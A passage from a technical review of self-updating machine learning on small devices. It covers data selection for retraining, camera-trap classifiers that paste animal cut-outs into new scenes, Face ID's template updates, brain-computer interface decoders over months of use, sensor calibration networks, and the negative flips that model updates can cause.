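A filter that drops easy images can also fail by learning to drop every image, which stops training. *Enabling On-Device CNN Training by Self-Supervised Instance Filtering and Error Map Pruning* (2020) uses a small network to predict the loss of each image, and the device trains only on those with a high predicted loss. The device never computes the true loss of a dropped image, so the filter gets no correction for dropping a useful one and can avoid all penalties by rating every image as easy. If only 10% of images have a high loss, such a filter is still right 90% of the time. To keep the filter from dropping everything, the researchers had to add an adaptive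 threshold, some sampling of uncertain cases and a weighted loss.

The clearest benefit of selection is the time and energy it saves. In *Lightweight Edge Learning via Dataset Pruning* (2026), both fell almost in proportion to the share of data removed, with a negligible loss of accuracy, although the tests used standard image collections rather than a drifting stream. *Advancing On-Device Neural Network Training with TinyPropv2* (2024) describes a method that skips backpropagation for examples below a threshold. A higher threshold saves more time but can lower accuracy, and the best value varies between datasets, so a developer has to tune it in advance.

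### Retraining on video every few seconds or minutes

Video provides far more images than any device can train on, so researchers have tested selection mainly on video. Labels usually come from a teacher, a large model whose predictions serve as the correct answers for a small one. Ekya, which Bhardwaj and colleagues presented in 2022, runs both prediction and retraining on a server near the cameras. It retrains in fixed time windows and divides the server's processor between the two jobs to maximise accuracy.

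That design needs a powerful server. In *Remembrall*, Ramanujam, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran Ekya on a Jetson Nano, a small board found on some drones. Retraining took 84% of the processor's time in the median video, and median accuracy was 60% lower than on a server's graphics card.

Remembrall, their own system, retrains on the board itself every 30 seconds. It keeps two copies of a small network. The specialised copy makes the predictions for the current scene, and the base copy holds what many scenes have in common. Each update starts from the base, so it needs few examples. Afterwards the device moves the base towards the new specialised model:

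base ← (1 − ν) × base + ν × specialised.

The step ν is 0.3 when a scene resembles the previous one and 0.05 when it does not. Ten similar scenes in a row reduce the original base's weight to about 3%, while a single odd scene, such as a tunnel, reduces it only to 95%.

Remembrall selects its examples in two stages. While the model is predicting, the device compares each object's features with those of recently chosen objects and keeps only objects that differ enough. The base model then ranks these candidates by entropy, and a larger network on the same device labels the top 5%. Titan, a selector from the group that built Delta, described below, also works in two stages.

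With very few examples, accuracy under random selection varied by up to 38% across 100 draws from the same scene. Random selection could match the accuracy of Remembrall's rule, but it needed 8 to 14 times as many examples. That difference matters a great deal on this board because prediction stops during training. Median accuracy was 69.3% with the complete system, 39.7% without the selection rule, and 47.6% without early stopping, which ends training once accuracy stops improving or the scene changes.

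Going from 200 to 500 examples raised accuracy by less than 3% but more than doubled the computation. Most updates took two to six seconds. Ramanujam and colleagues report median accuracies 43 to 45% higher than Ekya's on this class of hardware, though they had to adapt Ekya to a board that can't train and predict at the same time. They also note that accuracy on rare objects may improve little and that abrupt scene changes are still a problem.

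A camera can instead send its chosen frames to a server. In *Data-Efficient Stream-Based Active Distillation for Scalable Edge Model Deployment* (2025), the camera has a fixed budget of frames and must judge each frame as it arrives, because it can't store the video and choose later. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeSync*, rank the frames since the last update by the sum of their entropy and a recency score,

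recency = 1 / (1 + e^(−t/W)),

where W is the time since the last training. They define t as 0 for the newest frame and larger for older ones, which would give older frames the higher score, so the sign is probably a slip. With the sign reversed, recency runs from 0.5 for the newest frame to 0.27 for the oldest, while entropy over their six classes can run from 0 to 1.79. Uncertainty therefore decides most of the ranking.

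EdgeSync drops the lowest-ranked 30% of frames and sends the rest to a cloud server, where a teacher labels them. The server retrains only the last layers and returns the changed parameters. This table shows the results for seven cameras replaying online videos, with each video about 20 minutes long:

| Method | Accuracy | Upload (kbit/s) | Download (kbit/s) | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
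| Fixed model | 62.4% | 0 | 0 | – |
| One update at the start | 64.0% | 42 | 11 | – |
| Ekya, with training moved to the cloud | 68.7% | 255 | 358 | 103 s |
| AMS, an earlier cloud system | 68.9% | 255 | 353 | 114 s |
| EdgeSync | 72.1% | 178 | 1,836 | 21 s |

Filtering the frames accounts for only about one point of EdgeSync's lead in accuracy. When updates came at a fixed interval of 100 seconds, accuracy was about the same with and without the filter, so the gain probably comes from the faster updates that a smaller training set allows. But sending new parameters to the camera more often makes EdgeSync's download rate five times as high as Ekya's.

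In both studies, accuracy means agreement with a larger model's predictions, so any mistake the small model copies from its teacher counts as correct. The drift also happens over minutes, as a car drives from a suburb into a city centre. A camera trap that takes 64 photographs a day has plenty of time to train but very little data to train on.

### Adding data from a server

Data is scarce on phones too. *Delta* (Gong, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the average European takes about five photographs a day. It starts from a few labelled examples that a device has collected in a new context and adds similar labelled examples from a server, without sending the user's data to it.

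The server groups its own data into clusters, 20 for each class, and sends the device a small directory of the cluster centres. The device measures how similar each of its examples is to each centre and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1. If one example has similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 to three centres, dividing by 0.1, taking exponentials and normalising gives weights of about 73%, 27% and almost 0. The device uploads only the average weights, at most one kilobyte, and the server draws examples from the clusters according to these weights. The server also favours examples close to earlier contexts, to limit forgetting.

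Gong and colleagues simulated devices with five labelled examples per class in each context, to which the server added 25. These are the accuracies over all contexts, for the setting in each task that combined every kind of change:

| Task | Device's own data | Plus random server data | Plus matched server data (Delta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in corrupted photographs | 77.3% | 47.8% | 94.8% |
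| Activity from motion sensors | 81.0% | 61.1% | 90.3% |
| Spoken commands | 84.7% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Topic of news articles | 77.7% | 79.7% | 86.2% |

In these mixed settings, extra data chosen at random lowered accuracy by 20 to 30 points on the first two tasks. In settings with fewer kinds of change, random data raised accuracy on those tasks by 4 to 10 points, but matched data raised it by 15 to 27. But the set-up favours Delta because the server's pool came from the other half of the same datasets. A real server might have nothing similar to an unusual user's data. The method also assumes that someone has labelled the device's own examples correctly.

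### Pasting known animals into current scenes

Rastikerdar and Guan tested WildFiT, a camera-trap system, on the three Serengeti sites where their classifier lost between 9 and 60 points. WildFiT makes its own labelled data by pasting animals from old photographs into new empty frames, which cameras collect in large numbers. It can reuse old photographs because animals look much the same from one site to another. The pasted species is already known, so the label is certain.

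Before installation, developers use MegaDetector to find each animal in the training photographs and Segment Anything to trace its outline. The device stores the cut-outs, up to 350 of each species in the tests. On the device, the system places each animal roughly where it stood in its original photograph, pastes several animals if the species lives in herds, and matches nocturnal animals with night scenes. Together, these rules raised accuracy from 82.9% with random placement to 86.9%. Storing only 100 cut-outs per species lowered accuracy to 83.9%.

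Rastikerdar and Guan first tested the pasted images alone, at 27 Serengeti sites. The classifier averaged 70.0% without an update and 90.5% after training on animals pasted into 250 of each site's empty frames. The median gain was 15.5 points. At one site, accuracy rose from 3.8% to 98.5%, which suggests that a single class, perhaps the empty frames, made up most of its images. Training on images from two diffusion models gave averages of 86.1% and 87.4%, which they attribute to visible flaws in some of the images and changes to the animals and backgrounds. The diffusion models also took minutes to make a batch of images, compared with a fraction of a second for pasting. Blending whole images together gave an average of 82.8%.

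The test conditions were more favourable than deployment on a device. The 250 frames were drawn at random from each site's record, so a model could train on scenes from later in the year than some of its test images. Training also updated the whole network and included the original training images, whereas the on-device version updates only the final layer, the biases and the normalisation layers, and trains only on pasted images. The on-device version scored 86.9%.

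At one representative site, Rastikerdar and Guan also compared five sizes of EfficientNet, a family of image networks. The larger networks handled new places and later dates better, which reduced the need for updating but did not eliminate it, since all five improved substantially after training on new images from the site.

#### Why true labels did worse

The main test followed each site's images over time at 15 sites from the Serengeti project's first season, 27 from its fourth season and five from Enonkishu in Kenya. All the methods updated whenever WildFiT's trigger fired, and the two that used real animal images received one for each empty frame that WildFiT received.

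| Training data for updates | Serengeti, season 1 | Serengeti, season 4 | Enonkishu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site's animal images with pseudo-labels | 55.4% | 58.3% | 39.3% |
| The same images with true labels | 66.0% | 71.3% | 53.1% |
| Pasted images, one update at installation | 79.8% | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| Pasted images, updates after background drift | 91.1% | 87.1% | 75.8% |
| Pasted images, updates after either kind of drift (WildFiT) | 91.6% | 88.9% | 76.2% |

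Updating with pseudo-labels was probably worse than not updating, since the fixed model averaged 70.0% at the season 4 sites in the earlier test. Updating with true labels only roughly matched that average.

True labels did so poorly because the images that had them were few and unbalanced. Different species appear at different times. If a camera collects 80 animal images and its two most common species make up 71% of them, as at the StreamTrap cameras, only 23 images are left for all the other species, and some species will have none. A model that trains only on those 80 images learns the common animals and forgets the rest, even if every label is correct.

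WildFiT, by contrast, can draw on hundreds of cut-outs of every species at every update, a replay buffer that developers filled and labelled before deployment. The comparison therefore measures the value of that library as much as the value of site images. Adding the true-labelled site animals to the library would have been a fairer test of what labels contribute. The method can't teach the model a species that is missing from its library. It also assumes that animals keep the same appearance, which is false for hares that turn white in winter.

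To limit forgetting, the device also mixes older empty frames with recent ones and adds 20 images of each species to the number based on recent sightings. If recent sightings alone would give 90 images of wildebeest, 10 of zebra and none of hyenas, it trains on 110, 30 and 20.

### Deciding when to train

WildFiT checks for two kinds of drift. To detect background drift, it compares each new empty frame with the most recent one taken within an hour of the same time of day, so that nightfall does not count as drift. If a statistical test finds a significant difference between the distributions of their pixel values, WildFiT adds the new frame to its store and removes the oldest.

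For the animals, it uses a chi-squared test to compare the latest 100 predictions with the mix of species at the last update. In its simplest form, the test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all species. If the old mix was 50 wildebeest, 30 zebra and 20 hyenas, and the latest 100 predictions contain 35, 35 and 30, the sum is 4.5 + 0.8 + 5.0 = 10.3. With three species, a sum above 6.0 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the device raises an alarm. The counts come from the classifier, so the device would also raise an alarm if the classifier began to mistake zebra for hyenas.

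After an alarm, the device checks whether the change has reduced accuracy before it starts training. It uses images made by pasting in animal cut-outs that it keeps out of training. When the background has changed, it tests the current model on these animals in the new scenes. When the mix of species has changed, it reweights the accuracy it has already measured for each species to match the new mix. If the model is right on 95% of wildebeest, 90% of zebra and 60% of hyenas, the estimated accuracy falls from 86.5% under the old mix to 82.8% under the new one. WildFiT trains if the estimate is below the accuracy it recorded after the last update.

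Jeon and colleagues found in StreamTrap that simple signals from unlabelled images predicted no better than chance whether an update would help. This check addresses that weakness by using labelled test images, which measure accuracy directly even if they are artificial. But they can't show whether the retrained model will be better next month. In the example, the model may have lost accuracy only because hyenas are harder to recognise, and more training might not change that.

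When backgrounds drifted, the full trigger raised accuracy by up to 1.5 points over a fixed schedule of updates every 2 to 21 days, using the same number of updates. Choosing frames by the background test instead of at random raised accuracy by up to two points. The check raised it by up to one point when the mix of species drifted. These gains are small compared with the 12 points that repeated updating added over a single update at installation on the same 27 sites, so a fixed schedule would have provided most of the benefit.

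### What the updates cost in energy

The main reason to avoid unnecessary updates is to save battery power. Rastikerdar and Guan replayed 37 days of images from one Serengeti site on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small board with a graphics processor. WildFiT updated its model seven times, for about three minutes each. The whole run used 11.2 watt-hours (Wh). The updates took 5.4 Wh, at 2.79 kilojoules each. The accuracy check ran nearly 1,000 times and used roughly 3.9 Wh, about as much as five updates. The drift tests and image classification used the remaining 1.9 Wh or so.

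Training once a day would have taken 103 kJ (37 × 2.79 kJ), or about 29 Wh, so the trigger and its checks saved around 19 Wh. According to the paper, three AA batteries could power the system for those 37 days.

That conclusion depends on what the total includes. Over 888 hours, 11.2 Wh averages 13 milliwatts, far too little to keep such a board switched on. The figure includes idle power only around the moments of computation and seems to leave out standby between photographs. If the board drew one watt while waiting, it would use 888 Wh in 37 days, and choosing seven updates instead of 37 would barely change the total. To approach 11.2 Wh, something would have to turn the board off after each photograph and wake it within seconds of the next animal appearing, about 64 times a day. The breakdown also omits the energy used by the camera and its night flash.

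One training step with 32 images took 2 seconds on the Jetson and 68 seconds on the cheaper Raspberry Pi 5, so an update with the same number of steps would take nearly two hours on the Pi. It would also need about 4 GB of memory, thousands of times what a microcontroller has. The system can take pictures from a live camera, but all the results come from replayed images, so the tests did not cover dirty lenses, damp or failing batteries.

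### A cloud model that names new species

WildFiT needs a list of species in advance. Scout, which Rastikerdar and colleagues built on the same pasting method, starts from a camera's location and 250 of its empty frames. GPT-5 suggests the species likely to live there, and a server downloads photographs of them from iNaturalist, a public site for wildlife observations. The server then cuts out the animals, pastes them into the camera's empty frames and trains a compact classifier for the device.

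The classifier has a second output that estimates whether an animal is outside its current species list. If the score is 0.5 or higher, the camera uploads the photograph and GPT-5 names the animal. If the species is on the list, the device corrects its answer. If the species is known but missing from the current list, the server may prepare a classifier with a different list. If the species is new to the site, the server collects photographs of it, retrains the classifier and sends the new model to the device. The camera can then recognise the species on its own.

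The researchers replayed images from ten cameras in each of three regions. Every method but GPT-5 started with the ten most common species.

| | Serengeti | Nkhotakota | New Hampshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on every image | 87.4% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| Best of six systems with a fixed list | 70.4% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Scout | 76.6% | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5, species not on the starting list | 65.1% | 63.8% | 56.5% |
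| Scout, species not on the starting list | 55.5% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Scout's energy as a share of uploading every image | 38% | 41% | 29% |

The systems with fixed species lists scored zero on new species. Some could pass difficult images to a bigger model, but this didn't help because the bigger model had the same list. When GPT-5 chose the ten starting species from the location alone, Scout's accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points, so an operator can install it without an ecologist's list.

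Scout is weakest on the rarest animals. In New Hampshire, the species it discovered appeared 20 times on average, and the ones it missed appeared three times. With three appearances, the second output has only three chances to detect a species, and few sightings remain that could benefit from retraining. Ecologists most interested in those animals would still have to look through the pictures.

The energy figures cover prediction, uploads and downloads, but not the energy used in the cloud. The researchers measured prediction energy on a Jetson board after subtracting idle power, and estimated transmission energy from a modem's data sheet and regional network speeds. With a connection five times as fast as they assumed, uploading every image gave a slightly better balance of accuracy and energy than Scout did. With no connection, Scout can't update its model, so it suits sites with a weak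 but usable mobile signal.

### Changing parameters without training

Every system so far adapts by gradient descent. Persona, which Lv, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Device Data Distribution Real-time Shift via Prototype-based Parameter Editing*, designed for shopping apps and similar uses, avoids it after deployment. The device uploads its most recent data, such as the items a user has just viewed. A network in the cloud, which they trained on past data from many devices, turns them directly into changes to the parameters of the device model's last layers. The device then uses

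new weight = old weight + change, with the change limited to between −1 and 1.

The model could not adapt enough with a limit of 0.1 and became unstable with a limit of 5. To keep the changes small, the cloud stores several starting models for different groups of users and picks the one that needs the smallest change.

One test measured how often the item a user chose next was among the model's first five suggestions. For Amazon electronics, with the recommendation model GRU4Rec, the rate was 35.7% with no adaptation, 35.8% after ordinary retraining on the user's recent data and 42.3% with Persona. For beauty products the figures were 31.6%, 28.9% and 32.6%, and for films 64.9%, 65.2% and 66.0%. Persona therefore gained between one and nearly seven points over no adaptation, while retraining on so few examples lowered the rate for beauty products. On photographs of facial expressions, Persona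 beat retraining by one to three points.

An edit took 11 milliseconds and retraining took 63 seconds. The edit time is too short to include a typical round trip over a mobile network, but editing would still be much faster with one added. The network that generates the edits can only reproduce relations between data and parameters that held for past users. It does not overcome the impossibility results for unlabelled data, and it would produce the wrong edit for an aged sensor unlike any in its history.

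### Connection and privacy

| System | Source of labels | Trigger | What leaves the device | Without a connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildFiT | Cut-outs labelled before installation | Drift alarm, then an accuracy check | Nothing | Works fully |
| Remembrall | Larger model on the device | Every 30 seconds | Nothing | Works fully |
| Delta | User's few labels, plus server data | A new context | Similarity weights, up to 1 KB | Trains on its own few examples |
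| Scout | GPT-5 and public photographs | An unfamiliar animal | Photographs of unfamiliar animals | Keeps its current model |
| EdgeSync | Larger model in the cloud | Repeated; most urgent camera first | 70% of sampled frames | Keeps its current model |
| Ekya | Larger model | Fixed windows | Video, to a nearby server | No predictions |
| Persona | None after deployment | New user data | Recent raw data | Keeps its last edit |

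Delta's weights can still reveal roughly what a user is doing, such as whether a phone is in a pocket or on an arm, but it would be hard to reconstruct the original data from them. Persona sends exactly the data that on-device learning is supposed to keep private. Scout's uploads are mostly harmless, although they could include images of people walking past a camera, since people are also outside its list of species.

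Only WildFiT and Remembrall's approach are options for a forest camera with no signal, and Remembrall's needs a teacher model that is reliable at the site and small enough to run there. SpeciesNet would mislabel about three in ten images at a new site like Nkhotakota.

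## Evidence from systems in long use

The prototypes learned from recorded data, so their tests could not show whether a self-updating system stays accurate over months with a real user. Such published evidence is rare, partly because the researchers who develop methods and those who build applications mostly work on different problems. Pavan and colleagues sorted the works in their survey into these two groups and found little overlap in tasks or data. The method papers mostly cover image classification on standard collections such as CIFAR-10, a task that takes too much memory and computation for most useful microcontroller products. The application papers mostly deal with speech, body signals, movement and sensor calibration.

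Researchers on both sides test keyword spotting (recognising a few set words) on Google Speech Commands, and activity recognition from motion sensors on UCI-HAR. Biosignals, sensor calibration and anomaly detection have no standard benchmark, so each team collects its own data, and nobody can rank two calibration methods from their published results. Only six of the application papers deal with data that keep changing after deployment, two each on sensor calibration, brain signals and activity recognition. Most on-device learning papers also test their methods offline, on a recorded stream.

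The longest records come from larger hardware: phones, and computers connected to brain implants.

### How Face ID adds to a stored face

Face ID, which unlocks Apple's phones when the camera recognises the owner, has updated itself since 2017. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, a neural network trained on over a billion images turns each capture of a face into a mathematical representation. The phone stores the representations from enrolment, when the owner first scans their face, and compares later captures with them. Apple describes no changes to the network. Face ID therefore resembles a frozen feature extractor with a prototype classifier, in which only the stored examples change.

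Face ID can add a new capture to its stored data in two ways. After a successful match, it may keep the new representation if the quality is good enough, use it for a limited number of further matches, and then discard it. After a failed match, it takes another capture and adds that representation to the enrolled data, but only if the match quality was above a certain threshold and the user enters the passcode immediately. It discards this addition after a limited number of matches, or sooner if the user stops matching against it.

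Apple does not publish Face ID's thresholds, but suppose that match quality runs from 0 to 100, that the phone unlocks at 90, and that it can update Face ID after a failed match above 70. The owner shaves off a beard and scores 80. The phone asks for the passcode, and once the owner enters it, takes another capture and updates Face ID, so it recognises the shaved face the next morning. A friend who knows the passcode scores 30, so entering it unlocks the phone but does not update Face ID. MacRumors' *Apple Shares In-Depth Security Info on Face ID in New White Paper* (2017) gives shaving off a full beard as an example of a change that makes the phone ask for the passcode and then update.

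The second route selects near misses, which lie close to the boundary between owner and stranger. These are the most useful examples if their labels are correct, and here the label comes from the passcode, which is independent of the face. Selection by entropy also finds examples near the boundary, but the device then has to guess their labels. The passcode shows only that someone knows it, so Face ID also requires the face to resemble the owner's. A relative who looks like the owner and knows the passcode could pass both checks, and self-updating face recognition is also open to deliberate attacks.

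The first route relies on a pseudo-label, since Face ID's own match is the only evidence that the face is the owner's. The expiry rule limits how long a mistake can last, much as scheduled resets do in test-time adaptation. The drawback is that the phone learns nothing from a change too large to pass the lower threshold, even when the owner enters the correct passcode.

Apple says that these rules let Face ID keep up with dramatic changes in facial hair or makeup while minimising false acceptance. Nearly the same rules appear in Apple's original white paper, the *FaceID Security Guide*, so Apple has used them in a mass-market product for years. But it does not publish how often Face ID fails as a face changes, or how often it would fail without the updates, so the rules' effect on accuracy is unknown outside the company.

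### Handwriting from brain signals over 403 days

Studies of brain–computer interfaces measure accuracy over time. These systems record from electrodes in the brain, and a model called a decoder turns the signals into text or cursor movements. The signals drift over minutes or days because the electrodes shift and degrade and the neurons themselves change. The usual remedy is to have the user stop and copy set sentences, which provides new labelled data.

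*Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Fan, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) describes a decoder that gets its labels from the user's own writing. The participant, a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, imagined writing by hand while 192 electrodes recorded from the part of his brain that controls the hand. A recurrent network turned the signals into probable letters, and language models turned the letters into the most likely sentence.

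If the network reads "I wull go homr", the language models correct this to "I will go home", and the system stores the brain signals with the corrected sentence as their label. The network then trains on the new sentences mixed with older ones from a replay buffer, and stops when its training error falls below a set level. This training took about nine seconds after each sentence, while writing a sentence took about 36 seconds.

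The participant used the system in 15 sessions, about once a month. In each session he copied sentences from a screen, some with a fixed decoder and some with the updating one. In a few sessions Fan and colleagues reversed the order of the decoders in case practice or tiredness affected the result. They knew the correct text, so they could score both decoders, but the updates did not use that text. Over the 403 days, the fixed decoder got 26.5% of words wrong and the updating one got 6.2% wrong.

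The two decoders handled different sentences, so Fan and colleagues also replayed one set of recorded signals, from days 28 to 228, through several methods:

| Method | Words wrong |
|---|---|
| Fixed decoder | 23.2% |
| Aligning new signals with those of the first day, without labels | 23.0% |
| Updating on text corrected by the language models | 3.7% |
| Updating on the true text | 2.1% |

Updating on corrected text recovered about 92% of the gain from updating on true text. The alignment method had worked for cursor control, but handwriting signals vary in more dimensions and may be harder to align.

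The language models account for most of the success. Without their corrections, the network trained on its own letters and got 19.2% of them wrong, compared with 4.8% for the full system. Removing the replay buffer raised the error only to 6.4%, and updating only the network's input layer raised it to 7.0%. The input-layer result suggests that much of the drift was a simple transformation of the signals, which a small update can undo.

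The language models estimate how likely a sentence is in English, and these estimates do not depend on the brain signals. This independent information lets the method get around the impossibility results for unlabelled data, as knowledge of how pressure sensors age does for an engineer. The sequence of animals passing a camera is not constrained as strongly as English text is by spelling and grammar.

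The test conditions favored the method. The sentences came from a standard collection of published American English, which language models predict better than names or private abbreviations. Fan and colleagues also simulated worse labels by randomly changing letters in the true text, and found that the decoder's errors rose more slowly than the errors in its labels. But random mistakes partly cancel out in training, whereas a decoder that always confuses the same two letters would repeat the same wrong label whenever the language models failed to correct it.

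### Speech from brain signals at home

A second man, in his forties, could no longer speak intelligibly to strangers because of ALS. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, recorded from 256 electrodes in areas of his brain that control speech. The system collected labeled data by showing him a sentence on a screen and storing his brain signals with the displayed text as he tried to say it. This takes some of the user's time, but the labels are almost certain to be correct.

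After 30 minutes of prompted speech on the first day, the system decoded a 50-word vocabulary with 99.6% accuracy. With another 1.4 hours of data on the second day, it reached 90.2% on a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Accuracy rose to 97.5% by the 15th session and was the same over the last five evaluation sessions, more than eight months after the operation.

Some of the early improvement came from having more training data, so it does not measure how much drift the updates corrected. The evidence on drift comes from offline analyses, in which the decoder stayed accurate for at least 20 days without new training data and for several months with continuous fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues report a similar limit for an earlier handwriting decoder, which worked well on a new day less than a week after training but became significantly less accurate after more than two weeks. In both men, decoders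 stayed accurate for days or weeks without updates but needed them to stay accurate over months.

Accuracy is harder to measure in conversation because the correct text isn't known in advance. In the first 31 sessions the man produced 1,189 sentences of his own. Card and colleagues established what he had meant in 925 of them by asking him, using the context and examining the decoder's output. They found that 3.7% of the words in those sentences were wrong. In one session he confirmed what he had meant in all 43 sentences, and 2.5% of the words were wrong.

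*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) extends the record for this man to nearly two years. He used an improved system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. On prompted sentences, the system consistently decoded more than 99% of words correctly. He rated 92% of his own sentences as at least mostly correct.

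These two figures suggest that conversation is harder than the prompted test. His sentences averaged 11 words. At 99% accuracy, with errors spread at random, about one such sentence in 200 would contain two or more wrong words, but he rated about one in twelve as worse than mostly correct. Errors probably cluster in difficult sentences, which would explain part of the gap. However, Nature Asia (2026) also lists consistently high accuracy in natural conversation among the goals still to meet.

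### Sensors that learn their own error

The survey's two calibration papers come closest to the small devices in this field. Both use a network that learns how wrong a sensor is under different conditions. For a reading x, such as a pressure and a temperature, it predicts the error as

error(x) = w₀ + Σ wₖ · exp(−‖x − cₖ‖² / rₖ²).

Each neuron k has a centre cₖ, a radius rₖ and a correction wₖ, which applies fully at the centre and fades with distance. Suppose a barometer reads 0.6 hPa too low at 20 °C. When a trusted reference value arrives, the network adds a neuron centred on that reading with a correction of 0.6 hPa. Later readings near 20 °C get nearly the full correction, and a reading at 60 °C gets almost none.

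The network adds a neuron only if its prediction was clearly wrong and no existing neuron is close. Otherwise, it adjusts the neurons it has. It also deletes neurons that have stayed inactive for a set number of updates. It therefore forgets by design, which suits an ageing sensor.

Saccani, in *TinyRBF*, tested this on recorded data from barometers, with reference values arriving at random times. The errors are averages in hPa:

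| Conditions | Sensors | Days | Uncorrected | Reference every hour | Every day | Every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 25 | 0.596 | 0.034 | 0.161 | 0.296 |
| Repeated extreme heat and pressure | 92 | 12 | 1.792 | 0.083 | 0.562 | 1.078 |
| Newer model, most exposed once to heat or cold | 29 | 8 | 0.085 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.048 |

Under normal conditions, the network cut the error by 94% with hourly references and by 50% with one reference every three days. Part of the remaining error in the second case occurs because the network starts without any neurons, so the sensor stays uncorrected until the first reference arrives, on average about three days into the 25-day record.

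Saccani also placed six sensors outdoors beside a public weather station in Parma for 52 days, and afterwards used the network to correct the readings of four of them. For a sensor of pressure, temperature and humidity, the error fell by 80% with hourly references and by 33% with weekly ones. For a more accurate sensor of temperature and humidity, it fell by 61% with hourly references and by 1% with weekly ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because each combines errors in different units, such as degrees and percentage points of humidity. With hourly references, the network did no better than repeating the last reference until the next one arrived, so learning helped only when references were less frequent.

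Pau, Tognocchi and Marcon (2025), in *Learning Online MEMS Calibration with Time-Varying and Memory-Efficient Gaussian Neural Topologies*, applied the method to 21 motion sensors on a laboratory rig that exposed them to temperatures from −40 to 85 °C. It cut the accelerometers' error by 95% with a reference every five minutes and by 46% with one every three hours. It cut the error of the gyroscopes, which measure rotation, by 32 to 88%, while a small conventional network cut it by 57 to 98%.

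These tests also replay recorded data, and the motion recordings last only three and a quarter hours. Saccani chose the network's settings by how well they scored on the same data he used for the results, so a newly installed sensor would probably do somewhat worse. His references were also nearby. If a thermometer were corrected against a weather station ten kilometres away, the correction would include the temperature difference between the two places as well as the thermometer's own error.

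### Labels that arrive with ordinary use

In the systems that worked, correct answers were easy to obtain. A phone's owner has to enter the passcode after a failed match, and the handwriting decoder got a label from every sentence its user wrote. A public weather station publishes its readings whether or not anyone calibrates a sensor against them. Pavan and colleagues likewise conclude that, in the applications that succeeded in real deployments, the supply of labels was a design requirement from the start.

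In the window formula, more frequent labels mean less drift per example. Ten sentences, about six minutes of writing, were enough for Fan and colleagues' decoder to recover most of its lost accuracy. In Saccani's normal conditions, taking a reference every three days instead of every hour raised the remaining error almost ninefold, although the sensors drifted at the same rate. An ecologist who labels a camera's images twice a year goes far longer between labels.

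### Missing comparisons and missing failures

These records can't show how often such systems work. Each brain–computer interface study had one participant, and the two men differ in illness, age and number of electrodes. Fan and colleagues' participant served as his own control, and that comparison is good evidence that updating helped him. He could tell which decoder was updating and might have tried harder with it, but replaying the same signals through both decoders showed that extra effort didn't explain the gap. Neither study had a group of users without updates, so neither can show the typical benefit of updating or what share of people it wouldn't help.

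Published evidence overrepresents systems that work well. An implant that stops working in its third month can't produce a two-year record, and a company has little reason to report how often its phones learn the wrong face. Even complete figures from phones using Face ID would leave out people who turned it off because it worked so badly.

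## Tests of what an update can break, and the checks that catch it

A developer can test a fixed model once before installing it on every device, but devices that update themselves each end up with a different model. WildFiT retrained seven times in 37 days, so 1,000 cameras using it would produce about 7,000 different models in that time. WildFiT estimates its accuracy before it trains, but nobody would test the resulting models. If one update in a hundred did serious harm, about 70 of the models would be bad, and the operator would not know which.

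### Inputs that worked before the update

An update can break things even when accuracy rises. A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose a classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 test photographs. After an update, it gets 100 of its 200 earlier mistakes right, but it gets 60 of its earlier successes wrong. It is now right on 840 photographs, so accuracy has risen from 80% to 84%, although 6% of the inputs have broken. In general,

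change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

The change in accuracy shows only the difference between the share of inputs an update fixes and the share it breaks. A four-point gain could come from fixing 4% of inputs and breaking none, or from fixing 16% and breaking 12%.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured how common such flips are. They trained two copies of one large image network on the same data from different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences go each way, replacing one copy with the other breaks about 5% of inputs without raising overall accuracy. Even an upgrade from AlexNet, an early and much weaker network, to a modern one broke 3%.

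They also tried to reduce the flips with a method called focal distillation. It adds a penalty to the training loss when the new model's scores differ from the old model's, and the penalty is larger on examples that the old model got right. This table shows error rates and negative flips, in per cent, for ImageNet and for iNaturalist's photographs of species:

| New model | ImageNet: error | ImageNet: negative flips | iNaturalist: error | iNaturalist: negative flips |
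|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from a new random start | 30.3 | 6.4 | 41.1 | 7.8 |
| Retrained with focal distillation | 30.5 | 2.4 | 41.8 | 2.7 |
| Group of networks replacing another group | 26.0 | 1.7 | 35.4 | 2.0 |

The single old model had error rates of 30.2% and 40.7%. Compared with plain retraining, focal distillation removed about two thirds of the flips and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Averaging a group of networks gave fewer flips and higher accuracy than focal distillation, but it took 16 times as many parameters, too many for a small device.

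These results don't predict how on-device updating will behave. A device starts from its current parameters rather than a random point, and it often changes only the last layers, which limits how far its mistakes can shift to new examples. But it also trains on far less varied data. It could use focal distillation with little extra storage by keeping the old model's scores beside each example in its replay buffer, which for ten species means ten extra numbers per example.

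An even simpler remedy is to average the old and new parameters, as Jeon and colleagues did at their cameras. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) applies this to updates that add new data. According to *RAGFlip* (2026), a study of flips in search systems, this kind of averaging reduces negative flips and keeps the gains from the update.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) identifies adding new classes as the most likely cause of flips, because it narrows the gap between the right class's score and those of competing classes. Scout makes this kind of update when it adds species it has discovered. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether signals such as low confidence and disagreement between versions could predict which inputs will flip when a language model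 is updated, and found none that does so universally.

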